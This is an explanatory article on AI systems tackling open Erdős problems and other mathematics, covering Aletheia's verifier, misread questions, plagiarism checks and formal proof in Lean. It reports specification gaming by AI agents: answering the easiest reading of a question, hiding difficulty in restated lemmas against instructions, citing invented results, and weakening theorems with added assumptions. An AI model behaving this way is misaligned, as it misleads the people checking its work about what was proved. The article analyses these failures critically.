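Aletheia worked through the 700 open problems from 2 to 9 December 2025 and returned 212 answers that its Verifier marked as potentially correct. Mathematicians then sorted these in two stages. The first readers, mostly from outside the relevant field, narrowed the list quickly, and Feng and colleagues accept that this speed may have made the judgments noisier. By about 21 December, 27 candidates were left. Specialists read these closely and consulted outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new.

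The team eventually reached a definite verdict on 200 of the 212 answers:

| Human verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only for an unintended reading of the question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The remaining 12 were ambiguous. Only 27 candidates reached the specialists, so the first readers must have set aside at least 36 of the 63 technically correct proofs, presumably because these clearly didn't address the question Erdős was asking.

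More than two-thirds of the graded answers that Aletheia's Verifier had approved were wrong. The Verifier's false-acceptance rate can't be calculated from this figure alone, because it also depends on how many wrong proofs the Verifier rejected. Under the earlier probability model, even a fairly strict checker will pass more wrong proofs than right ones if the problems are hard enough. The Verifier spared the team from reading answers to 488 problems, which the team could not have managed, but nobody knows how many correct proofs were lost that way.

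Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, advised the team to display these figures prominently. Feng and colleagues add that people who argue that AI is accelerating mathematics usually present only the successes and leave out the hours mathematicians spend checking wrong proofs, tracking down subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions.

### Fifty valid proofs of the wrong statement

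In the main paper, Feng and colleagues report that when a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even if any expert would see that the author meant something else. They compare this to the specification gaming seen in other machine-learning systems, which satisfy the letter of a task in a way its author did not intend.

Most of the misreadings came from differing conventions. Bloom's site explains which definitions it uses, but the team hadn't given Aletheia those explanations. The word "complete" was one source of confusion. In one common usage, a sequence of whole numbers is complete if every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct terms, and strongly complete if this remains true after we delete any finite number of terms. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) are complete because every whole number can be written in binary. Without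 the 1, the powers add up only to even numbers, so the sequence isn't strongly complete. If a problem says "complete" but means "strongly complete", a remark about binary numbers could look like a full solution.

In other cases the problem was misstated, either because someone had copied it wrongly onto the website or because Erdős had left out a condition. The resulting question was often, but not always, trivial.

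Aletheia's loop probably makes this worse, even if the Generator doesn't favor easy readings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in 20 adopts a trivial reading and that these attempts always succeed, while attempts at the intended question succeed once in 200. About ten sound proofs would then answer the trivial question for every one that answers the intended question. The Verifier has no reason to reject any of them, and the loop stops at the first proof that passes.

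Bloom makes the opposite choice when a problem is ambiguous. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a set of 68 open problems for testing AI systems, and several were originally loosely worded. For each of these, Bloom chose the version that seemed to capture the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest one.

### Erdős-75, where Erdős made the mistake

Problem 75 is about graphs, which are points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that no two joined points match. An independent set is a group of points with no lines between them, so they can all share a colour. The question, as worded on Bloom's site, was whether some graph needs ℵ₁ colours (the smallest uncountable infinity) even though every large finite piece of it contains a very large independent set. Specifically, for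 any ε above 0, every piece with n points must contain an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) points once n is large enough.

Aletheia answered yes, in three steps:

1. It cited a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson, which provides graphs that need ℵ₁ colours but whose finite pieces need many colours only if they are enormous. We can choose how enormous.
2. Aletheia chose a double exponential. A piece that needs k colours then has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) points, so a piece with n points needs at most log₂(log₂ n) + 3 colours.
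3. In any colouring, the points that share a colour form an independent set. The most common colour covers at least n divided by the number of colours, which is more than n^(1−ε) for large n.

With 65,536 points, for example, seven colours are enough, so at least 9,363 points share a colour. The proof is correct and the problem isn't trivial, but experts already knew that the result followed from Lambie-Hanson's theorem.

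Outside experts then told the team that this wasn't the intended problem. Bloom's site had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated it there. The correct version, which appears in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi and in another paper from 1995, also requires the graph to have exactly ℵ₁ points. A graph that needs ℵ₁ colours has at least that many points, but it can have far more, and allowing more makes such graphs easier to build.

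Another internal DeepMind model used that freedom on a stronger version, which requires independent sets containing a fixed share of the points. Its graph has a point for every pair (x, y) with x before y in a very long ordered list, and joins (x, y) to (y, z). To find a large independent set in a finite piece, we can assign each entry of the list to group A or B by coin toss, then keep the pairs whose first entry is in A and whose second is in B. Two kept pairs can't be joined, because their shared entry would have to be in both groups. On average a quarter of the pairs are kept, so some choice of groups keeps at least a quarter. The team had to repair one step by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute. The ordered list has more than ℵ₁ entries, so the graph resolves only the misstated question.

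Aletheia's Verifier could not have caught this by reading the proof more carefully, because the proof matched the problem statement. As with the archaic definition in FirstProof's problem 5, the mistake was in something that the Generator and the Verifier shared. To catch it, a checker would have to look beyond the statement, for instance at Erdős's other papers, or treat an unexpectedly easy proof as a warning. Jiang and colleagues point out that even a computer-checked formal proof may not address the intended problem.

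### How new were the 13?

After removing the flawed proofs and the misreadings, the team had to find out whether anyone had published the answers before. This search, together with the question of what each problem meant, took longer than checking the proofs. The 13 results fell into four groups:

| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| New solution to the whole problem | 652, 1051 |
| New solution to part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
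| Correct solution that turned out to exist already | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Published solution that Aletheia located | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

The team at one point believed that nine of the solutions were new. That count fell to five in the January report and later to four, always because earlier solutions were found in the literature rather than because of mathematical errors. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty, and find it plausible that mathematicians had already found the remaining four solutions but not thought them worth publishing.

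The new results were modest. Problem 652 follows directly from a published theorem by János Pach and Micha Sharir, which Aletheia cited with the wrong exponents and a theorem number that the team couldn't find. In problem 654, Erdős asked whether n points in the plane, no four on a circle, must include one with nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia gave a counterexample with points at plus and minus powers of 3 on one axis and plus and minus powers of 2 on the other. Each point is equally far from both points in any plus-and-minus pair on the other axis, so it has fewer than three-quarters of n different distances to the others. An earlier version of the problem also forbade three points on a line. Aletheia noticed that condition but gave a wrong answer for that version.

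Problem 397, one of the rediscoveries, concerns the central binomial coefficients, the middle numbers in the even-numbered rows of Pascal's triangle. It asks whether only finitely many products of different ones are equal. Aletheia found an infinite family of equal products, which can be checked with some arithmetic. In the smallest case, the coefficients numbered 3, 4 and 50 have the same product as those numbered 2, 6 and 49. A nearly identical question, which a commenter on a mathematics forum had called "too easy", appeared on a 2012 test for choosing China's Olympiad team.

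Finding an old solution can still be useful. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a GPT-5.2 solution to problem 333, saying it might be the first fully autonomous solution of an Erdős problem. DeepMind's team could correct this within hours because Aletheia had already found the answer in a 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman, published before the question itself. Barreto later co-authored DeepMind's report.

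### Subconscious plagiarism

Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for an AI system reproducing something from its training data without crediting the source. To test for copying, they searched Aletheia's logs for the published solutions. The logs show which pages Aletheia opened during a run, but not what the base model had learned in training, so not finding a solution there can't rule out subconscious plagiarism.

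The most suspicious case is Problem 1089, which the team considers very likely to be subconscious plagiarism. The problem asks how many points in a space of many dimensions guarantee a given number of different distances. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had answered it in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that it was Erdős's question. In its reasoning, Aletheia never opened that paper, but it mentioned the sequel many times, which has almost the same title and authors.

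The evidence for an independent discovery is stronger for problem 935. Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's site, pointed out that Aletheia's construction matched one van Doorn had posted on another problem's page on 20 November 2025. According to the logs, Aletheia never opened that page, and the comment postdates the base model's training data, so Aletheia didn't copy it. Specialists already knew the method well, though, and the team rates the result as a graduate exercise. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from reproducing a known solution to legitimately recombining known techniques, and note that it can be hard to place a particular proof within it.

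### The proof of Erdős-1051

Problem 1051 is the best result of the run. Take increasing whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, with aₙ eventually larger than c^(2ⁿ) for some fixed c above 1. This lower bound has about twice as many digits at each step. The question is whether the sum

1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

must be irrational. Aletheia proved that it must, by assuming the opposite and reaching a contradiction. In outline:

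1. Suppose the sum is a fraction p/q. Let Pₙ be the product of the first n numbers, and let Rₙ be the part of the sum from 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) onwards. Multiplying the whole sum by qPₙ gives a whole number, and so does multiplying each term before Rₙ. The remainder, qPₙRₙ, is therefore a positive whole number, so it is at least 1.
2. This limits how far the sequence can jump, because no term can be much larger than q times the product of all the earlier ones. The growth then has to settle down, with aₙ behaving roughly like L^(2ⁿ) for a single number L above 1.
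3. The exponents 2, 4, 8, up to 2ⁿ add up to almost 2 × 2ⁿ, so Pₙ grows roughly like L^(2 × 2ⁿ). The remainder Rₙ is close to its first term, 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁), which shrinks roughly like 1/L^(3 × 2ⁿ).
4. The shrinking wins, so qPₙRₙ approaches 0. But step 1 showed that it is always at least 1.

Looking at the tail of a series this way is a classical idea, but the team found no earlier human argument that seemed to have directly inspired this proof.

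The report's proof of problem 1051 comes from a run made for an ablation experiment, not from the December run. Five mathematicians graded the December proof, and one rejected it because an important step rested on "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". The other four thought the step standard enough to accept. They still disagreed after a debate, so the team used the ablation output instead and published both outputs in its log. It's unclear from the report's footnote whether the ablation run used Aletheia's full loop. This matters a little because Deep Think alone also solved 1051. Barreto has since translated the published solution into Lean, which confirms the result but doesn't settle whether the disputed step was acceptable.

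*Irrationality of rapidly converging series* (2026) extends the result to many slower-growing sequences. It adds a mild condition and replaces the doubling in the growth condition with growth by the golden ratio, about 1.618. Deep Think suggested one generalisation and gave a rough argument for it. The human authors then weakened the growth condition, completed the proof and found examples showing that some of the results are essentially the best possible.

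### A scale for autonomy and significance

To keep readers from overrating such results, Feng and colleagues propose a scale modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. A letter gives the level of autonomy: H for mainly human work, C for real collaboration, and A for essentially autonomous work by the AI. A number gives the mathematical significance:

| Level | Significance | Results that came from the Erdős run |
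|---|---|---|
| 0 | An Olympiad problem or an exercise for PhD students | 652, 654, 935, 1040 (all A0) |
| 1 | New, but not enough for a research paper | 1051 (A1) |
| 2 | Publishable in a reputable journal | The extension of 1051 (C2) |
| 3 | A major advance, fit for one of the top five journals | None |
| 4 | A landmark of generational importance | None |

Aletheia's paper on eigenweights is rated A2, the highest rating of any of its autonomous results. Level 2 is deliberately broad and covers nearly everything that professional mathematicians publish.

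The separate letter and number are useful because "AI solves Erdős problem" could describe any result rated A0 or higher. But the letter A describes only who produced the mathematics. Aletheia wrote the proof of 1051 by itself, but a team of mathematicians had to pick it out of 212 answers. The word "semi-autonomous" in the title of DeepMind's report describes the whole project more accurately.

### What has happened to the problems since

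Some of the results look less new than they did in January. Problem 652 now counts as proved, but GPT-5.2 Pro also solved it, using a theorem that Surya Mathialagan had published in 2021. *Solution to a Problem of Erdős Concerning Distances and Points* (Grayzel, 2026) gives a full solution, based on a Gemini response, to problem 659, which is about sets of points with few distances. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 659* traces the grid of points in that solution to a 2006 paper by Pieter Moree and Robert Osburn.

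Aletheia correctly answered one of the two questions in problem 1040. The first is whether a set's transfinite diameter, a measure of how spread out the set is, determines the smallest area that certain polynomials can enclose. Aletheia showed that it doesn't, using two sets with the same transfinite diameter but different smallest areas. Its answer to the second question, about sets with a transfinite diameter of 1 or more, misapplied a partial result. In September 2026, *A solution to the Erdős Problem #1040* (2026) proposed an answer to the second question. The answer was found with GPT-6 Astra, and only other AI agents had checked it.

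Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Carlo Pagano, a co-author, told Scientific American that it was important to test AI on problems of broader interest too. Bloom agrees that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods, but he makes an exception for three solved later, numbers 90, 146 and 183. Number 90 is the famous unit distance conjecture from 1946, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The low significance of Aletheia's results is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do with Erdős problems today.

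In response to the high failure rate, DeepMind says the December run used a weaker base model. Aletheia's later FirstProof answers were right far more often, but those problems all had short known proofs, whereas many of the 700 may have no proof within reach. DeepMind could separate the effect of the model from that of the problems by running the newer Verifier on the 200 graded answers from December and counting how many of the 137 flawed ones it still passes. A better model may help less with the 50 misreadings, since it was the January model that misread FirstProof's problem 5.

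## Checking in English compared with checking by computer

The graders of Aletheia's December proof of Erdős problem 1051 never agreed on whether one step needed more detail. In Lean, a tool for checking proofs by computer, a program settles such questions by accepting or rejecting the proof. Leonardo de Moura created Lean, which was released in 2013, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted tool of its kind.

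### How Lean checks a proof

The earlier claim that two odd numbers always add up to an even one can be written in Lean like this:

```
theorem odd_add_odd (m n : Int)
    (hm : ∃ a : Int, m = 2 * a + 1)
    (hn : ∃ b : Int, n = 2 * b + 1) :
    ∃ c : Int, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

Everything before the first `by` is the statement. It says that if m and n are each 1 more than twice a whole number, then m + n is twice a whole number. The last three lines are tactics, commands that build the proof. The two `obtain` lines take the numbers a and b from the assumptions. The last line uses a + b + 1 as the number c, and `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, confirms that it works.

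Lean converts the tactics into a proof term, a full record of every logical step, which a small program called the kernel then checks. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describes the kernel as trusted and the proof terms as untrusted. The kernel rejects any step that breaks the rules, even if a tactic has a bug or a language model writes nonsense. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, points out that other programs can check an exported copy of the proof to guard against a bug in the kernel itself.

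Lean also has a placeholder called `sorry`, which closes any goal without a proof so that people can work on unfinished files. A strict check has to reject any proof that uses `sorry` or adds new axioms. *Numina Fuse* (2026), a tool for translating mathematics into Lean, counts a proof only if a program called Comparator can replay it in the kernel using three standard axioms.

Lean would reject the earlier faulty proof that wrote both odd numbers as 2a + 1, because the second number being odd doesn't imply that it can be written with the same a. But if the statement contained the same mistake, it would cover only pairs of equal numbers, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. The kernel checks the proof against the statement and has no access to what the writer meant.

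Passing the computer check therefore shows that a particular formal statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions. Jiang and colleagues separate this from whether the statement captures the intended problem, whether the result is new, and whether it matters.

### DeepMind's case for prose

A prose proof can cite any published theorem, whereas the author of a Lean proof has to prove any theorem that nobody has formalised, using what is available. Aletheia's answer to problem 75, for example, cited a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson in one line. In Lean, that line could have required formalising Lambie-Hanson's proof and everything it depends on. Feng and colleagues argue in the Erdős report that the lack of formalised research significantly restricts the tools a model can use.

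Feng and colleagues go further in the main paper's conclusion, writing that formal systems could not yet even formulate the questions of interest on most research frontiers. Stating a theorem in Lean requires a definition of every object in it. Many research subjects had no such definitions, so a system that worked only in Lean could not have attempted problems in them.

The slowest work on the Erdős run was deciding what each question meant and searching for earlier solutions. Formal verification would not have helped with either, even for problems that could be stated in Lean.

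Models were also much worse at writing Lean than at writing prose. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) compare the two on 30 problems of up to medium Olympiad difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.2% with one prose attempt per problem. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro proved only 20% in Lean, even with 128 attempts per problem, and giving it a correct prose proof to translate did not raise that figure.

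### The case for a formal check

Aletheia's Verifier approved many wrong proofs in the Erdős run, and it passed a false step in FirstProof's problem 7. Checking with Lean reduces b, the chance in the earlier probability model that the check passes a wrong proof, to practically zero. An accepted proof is then a correct proof of the formal statement, however hard the problem is. A loop that uses Lean can also run for as long as the budget allows without accumulating false acceptances.

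Formal checking lowers *a*, the chance that a right idea gets through. An agent may find the right argument but fail to write it in Lean, in which case it returns nothing. Aletheia's designers accepted losing some right ideas, but with the models of early 2026, a formal check could have eliminated most of their solutions.

A formal check also leaves mathematicians less to read. They have to go through all of a prose proof, but with a Lean proof they can concentrate on the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter. Some doubt remains about whether these express the intended result, and it can be serious.

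### AlphaProof Nexus

DeepMind had completed a large test of formal checking by May 2026. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a framework for agents that combine Gemini models with Lean. The user supplies a Lean file with the theorem stated and `sorry` in place of the proof. Markers show which parts the agent may edit, and a validator checks at the end that the agent hasn't tampered with the statement.

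In the basic agent's loop, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, Lean tries to compile it, and any error message goes back to the model. If gaps remain at the end of a round, the model adds a note on its findings from that round, and the next round starts from that file. Several copies of the agent can run in parallel without sharing anything.

The full agent can also send a single gap to AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialised Lean prover, which may return a proof, a disproof or nothing. Another addition is a shared collection of unfinished proofs. Because Lean can only pass or fail a proof, a cheaper Gemini model compares the unfinished ones for plausibility, clarity and novelty and gives them ratings like those of chess players. The agent uses these ratings to choose which proofs to develop.

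The team ran the full agent on 353 Lean statements of open Erdős problems, and it solved nine. Two of them, both parts of problem 12, had been open for 56 years. Each of the nine cost a few hundred dollars to solve, not counting the much larger search through the problems it failed to solve.

In Problem 125, A is the set of numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and B is the set of numbers that do so in base 4. The question is whether the share of whole numbers up to N that can be written as a + b, with a from A and b from B, stays above some fixed positive level as N grows. Counting can't settle this, because up to any large limit there are more pairs than whole numbers. But A has a gap just below each power of 3 and B has one just below each power of 4, and where two such powers nearly coincide, the sums have a gap too. For example, the largest number in A below 81 is 40 and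 the largest in B below 64 is 21, so 62 and 63 can't be sums. The agent's proof uses such near-coincidences to thin out the sums repeatedly, until their share is as close to zero as we like for some values of N.

In the published trace of this problem, the agent first guessed that the answer was no and split the proof into four claims. AlphaProof proved three. The agent broke the fourth into smaller lemmas, and after several more edits AlphaProof proved them all.

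Problem 125 also shows that a proof can pass formal checking and still answer the wrong question. The first Lean version took "density" to mean natural density, which exists only if the share settles at a fixed value. After the agent solved that version, the question was corrected to ask about lower density, the lowest level the share keeps returning to, and the agent solved this harder version too. In another case, the agent solved a problem of the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Lean did not prevent this kind of mistake, which Aletheia had also made with many Erdős problems.

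For a second test, Gemini translated 492 open questions from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean. The agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the correct first few terms of its sequence, which catches some bad translations. It then proved 44 conjectures that people judged to be correctly translated and previously unproved.

### The simple loop did almost as well

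Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave the basic agent 100 attempts at each of the nine Erdős problems, and it solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on the two hardest, 125 and 138, but the basic agent was cheaper on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute the basic agent's success to better models and the compiler's feedback.

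This is good evidence that a capable model and a reliable check can achieve a lot without a complex agent. However, the team tried the basic agent only on problems that the full agent had already solved. Nobody knows how many of the other 344 it would have solved, or what it would have cost to find the nine in the first place.

Nexus solved 2.5% of its Erdős statements, compared with 1.9% for Aletheia, and most of Aletheia's 13 good answers already existed. The rates aren't directly comparable, because Nexus used a newer model and could attempt only problems with a Lean statement. The systems differ more in the work they left for people. DeepMind's mathematicians had to pick Aletheia's 13 good answers out of 212, whereas for Nexus they had to check whether each Lean statement matched Erdős's question.

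In the highest-rated failed attempts, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, despite instructions not to. Elsewhere it marked a gap as an established result from the literature, but the result turned out to be invented. A verifier reading prose might accept such a claim, but in Lean the gap stays visibly unproved.

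### LEAP

LEAP, published in June 2026, comes from researchers at Google Cloud, DeepMind and the University of California, Los Angeles, including Quoc Le and Thang Luong, who also worked on Aletheia. It uses only general-purpose models, with no specialised prover.

For each theorem, LEAP first writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and revises it using the compiler's errors. If this fails, it writes an informal plan with new lemmas and then a Lean proof of the theorem that takes those lemmas as given. Once Lean accepts that proof, LEAP treats each lemma as a new goal and repeats the procedure. It stores all the goals in a shared graph, so a lemma proved for one plan is available to the others.

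A valid plan can still be useless, because the new lemmas may be as hard as the theorem. LEAP therefore has a second model review each plan before the search continues. LEAP solved the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam contest within two runs with this reviewer, but failed eight times without it. In one failure, it unfolded a definition and then folded it back, which produced a "new" lemma identical to the original theorem. This is only one problem, but the failure resembles the one seen in Nexus. The reviewer does much the same job as Aletheia's Verifier, except that its mistakes can make LEAP waste time or drop a good plan but can't make it return a false proof.

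The base model was Gemini 3.1 Pro throughout this comparison:

| System | Putnam 2025 | Olympiad problems, basic set | Advanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone, 128 attempts | 0 of 12 | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent adapted to Gemini, 2 runs | Not reported | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| LEAP, 2 runs | 12 of 12 | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Much of what LEAP missed was geometry, because geometry is awkward to write in Lean without special tools. LEAP had no web access or reference proofs, but it also proved all nine of the Erdős statements that Nexus had solved.

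Kung and colleagues also compared revising with starting again. Gemini proved 36.6% of the basic set with one first attempt and up to 20 revisions based on Lean's errors, against 20.0% with 128 fresh attempts. Aletheia may gain less from revising, because its Reviser depends on criticism that may be wrong, while Lean's feedback is exact. The benefit also depends on whether the model can use the feedback, since Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model specialised for Lean, gained nothing from it.

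Writing Lean has since become much less of an obstacle. *Eureka* (November 2026), which presents a public proving service, reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash proved 670 of the 672 problems on PutnamBench, a set of Putnam problems in Lean. Generating text took most of the run time, and Lean's checking took only 9%.

### Prose first, Lean afterwards

The two kinds of checking can also work together. A model finds a proof in prose, where it can easily skip details and change direction, and an agent then translates it into Lean. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) describes a project of this kind that began with Deep Think.

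The theorem concerns a plasma (a gas of charged particles) that has stopped changing. Under certain technical conditions, its particles have the same bell-shaped spread of velocities everywhere, there is no electric field, and the magnetic field is constant. Deep Think produced the proof in a five-turn conversation on 28 February 2026. Ilin checked the proof by hand and found nothing to correct, though some supporting theorems needed exact references.

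Mathlib, Lean's main library of formalised mathematics, lacked the definitions needed even to state this theorem, as one would expect from DeepMind's February argument. But Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, with help from the Lean prover Aristotle, wrote the missing definitions and the whole formal proof in ten days. The result has 10,445 lines, roughly half of them supporting material. Ilin wrote none of the code but spent about 50 hours supervising. The only expense was a $200 subscription, although the computation would have cost about $6,300 at normal prices.

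Ilin's hardest problem was that the agent kept weakening the theorem. When a lemma was difficult, Claude Code tended to add it to the main theorem as an assumption. After four days the theorem had 42 assumptions, and the final version has 12. Lean doesn't flag this, because a theorem with extra assumptions is still a theorem. In the extreme case, an agent could assume the conclusion and prove it in one line.

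Ilin dealt with this by objecting repeatedly and telling the agent to review its own work as a hostile referee. A separate theorem confirms that the 12 assumptions can all hold at once. If they contradicted each other, anything would follow from them, and a theorem built on them would be worthless. Even after Lean had accepted the complete proof, an expert found a definition that didn't match its intended meaning.

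The agent system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) used 8,513 lines of Lean to formalise the paper that extends Aletheia's proof of problem 1051. Aristotle worked on the same paper for tens of hours and failed to formalise it.

A formal proof doesn't always have to follow the prose proof line by line. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a proof needs a number at least as large as both A and B, which are non-negative. The prose proof used the larger of the two, while the agent used A + B + 1, which made the later inequalities easier for Lean's arithmetic tactics.

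Revising a proof in prose can also help a Lean agent. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports that, on one Putnam problem, the agent reached a formal proof after five rounds of refining its informal proof, but not after ten rounds of independent informal attempts.

### Is formal mathematics still scarce?

By February 2026, large-scale formalisation was already possible with enough human help. Gauss, an agent from Math, Inc., verified prize-winning proofs about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, producing roughly 200,000 lines of Lean by Ju and colleagues' count. For comparison, Mathlib has over a million lines, according to Lean's website. Human experts wrote about 22,000 lines of definitions and statements for Gauss to work from, according to Ilin.

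By autumn, AI systems were both producing research and formalising it. Liu notes that OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August, all with Lean certificates. In October it published a collection of 121 problems in theoretical computer science. Chen and colleagues count 22 that still lacked a full Lean proof, so 99 had one. Their system then completed three of the 22 using open-weight models. One of those proofs needed about a hundred auxiliary claims.

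DeepMind's claim that most frontier questions couldn't be stated in formal systems is therefore out of date for theoretical computer science, and probably for other subjects close to what Mathlib covers. It may still hold in subjects that need long chains of new definitions. Mathlib contains only a small part of mathematics, but this matters less when an agent can add what is missing in days.

The other half of DeepMind's argument, about meaning, has held up better. Chen and colleagues tested their agent on translating 143 statements from theoretical computer science into Lean. Nearly all the translations compiled, but only 57–62% preserved the original meaning, depending on the base model. General coding agents using the same models did worse. If an agent then proved one of the unfaithful statements, Lean would accept the proof. So a person, or a model reading prose, still has to compare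 the Lean statement with the original.

The two kinds of check catch different faults:

| Fault | Model reading prose | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| A false step, or a theorem used without one of its conditions | Sometimes catches it | Catches it |
| A cited theorem that doesn't exist | May catch it by looking up the source | Catches it, because the theorem needs a proof |
| A statement or definition that differs from what was meant | May catch it by comparing it with the original | Doesn't catch it |
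| A result that someone has already published | May catch it by searching | Doesn't catch it |
| A result of little mathematical interest | Can offer an opinion | Doesn't catch it |

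## The argument that more computing time was not enough

Checking a proof takes computing time, whether a language model or Lean does it. DeepMind could have used that time to let Deep Think work longer on each answer. Feng and colleagues concluded that such "inference-time scaling alone would not be sufficient" for research mathematics. Their evidence comes from two benchmarks and two small ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace part of a system to see what it contributes.

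### Three meanings of scaling

In AI, scaling means putting more resources into a system. The resources can go to three places:

- Training. A company trains a larger model, or trains one for longer or with better methods. This changes the model's parameters, and every later answer benefits.
- Inference-time compute. The parameters stay the same, but the model does more work before it answers a question.
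- More attempts. The model answers the same question many times, and a person or a program picks one of the answers.

DeepMind's conclusion is about inference-time compute. It isn't an argument against better training, which DeepMind continued to pursue.

A longer run is not clearly distinct from more attempts, because Deep Think uses extra compute to explore more ideas in parallel, which is a bit like making many attempts and merging them. The question is whether Aletheia's separate Verifier gives better results than this internal process for the same compute.

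DeepMind's argument has four premises:

1. On Olympiad problems, Deep Think's accuracy rises with inference-time compute and then levels off.
2. On PhD-level exercises its accuracy also rises, but stays much lower.
3. Expert mathematicians who assessed the model found that its mistakes and inventions made it much less useful for the long arguments that research requires.
4. Aletheia scores higher than Deep Think with the same base model and similar or less compute.

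The experts' assessment comes without numbers, so the argument depends mostly on the benchmark scores.

### The two benchmarks

IMO-ProofBench is a public set of 60 problems that ask for full proofs. DeepMind built it while preparing for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and used it to compare its systems. The harder half, called Advanced, has 30 problems: 18 new, six altered from the 2024 IMO, and six from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, graders give each proof 0 to 7 points. A perfect score on Advanced is 210 points, and each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

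FutureMath Basic, DeepMind's set of PhD-level exercises, is private, so nobody outside DeepMind can check how hard the exercises are, whether they resemble research, or how strictly the graders marked the answers.

To draw the curves, Feng and colleagues ran Deep Think once on each problem at each level of compute, without tools. Human experts graded the results. With only one run, the team could not pick the best of several answers, but chance could affect the results more.

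| | IMO-ProofBench Advanced | FutureMath Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 30 | Not published |
| Deep Think, July 2025 gold-medal version | 65.7% | Not shown |
| Deep Think, January 2026, best result | About 90% | About 38% |
| Aletheia, same January base model | 93% | About 46% |
| Did Aletheia have web search? | No | Yes, on at least one exercise |

The approximate figures come from the charts that Luong and Mirrokni published.

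### Did the curves level off?

On the Olympiad problems, Deep Think improved substantially as Feng and colleagues increased the compute by orders of magnitude, and then its curve flattened. The evidence for a plateau is weaker on the PhD-level exercises, where the curve starts at 0%, reaches 30% early, fluctuates, and ends at its highest point, about 38%.

DeepMind soon changed its description of this curve. In the first version of the main paper, dated 10 February 2026, Feng and colleagues wrote that performance on FutureMath "saturated at a significantly lower accuracy". In a copy dated one day later, they wrote instead that the exercises showed a similar scaling law with significantly lower accuracy. They kept the conclusion that more compute would not be enough.

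The newer wording fits the chart better, but it weakens the argument. More compute is wasted if a curve has flattened, but if it is still rising at its last point, we know only that the amounts DeepMind tried were not enough. DeepMind could reply that the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute used, and a system might eventually reach 60% but be too expensive to use. That would be an argument about cost, and it would need an estimate of how much compute 60% would take.

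Where scores plateau also depends on the model. Between July 2025 and January 2026, DeepMind trained a stronger version of Deep Think that needed about a hundredth of the compute to match its predecessor on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, and that reached much higher scores when it used more. This roughly hundredfold reduction from better training is far larger than the only reduction Feng and colleagues quantify for Aletheia's loop, a factor of about two on the Erdős problems it solved.

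### What extreme compute did on one Olympiad problem

Problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad, which the gold-medal system had failed to solve, gives an idea of what more compute can and can't do. The task is to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column.

The answer is 2,112, which is 2025 + 45 + 45 − 3, where 45 is the square root of 2025. The same formula gives 4 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 5 tiles for a 4 × 4 grid, with a 2 × 2 tile in the middle and a 1 × 2 tile along each side.

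The July model made no meaningful progress on this problem, even with extreme amounts of compute. The January model got the right answer and the right arrangement of tiles at a setting of 2¹² on DeepMind's compute scale. But its argument that no arrangement could use fewer tiles relied on "a known theorem in discrete geometry" that Feng and colleagues think probably doesn't exist. Their experts would have given the solution only 1 to 3 points out of 7.

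The team then gave the solution back to the model and asked it to replace the advanced theorems with elementary arguments. At a setting of 2⁸, a sixteenth of the compute, the model wrote a proof that the team accepted as correct. The proof establishes the lower bound by counting the corners of the rectangles and showing that any arrangement of uncovered squares requires extra tiles.

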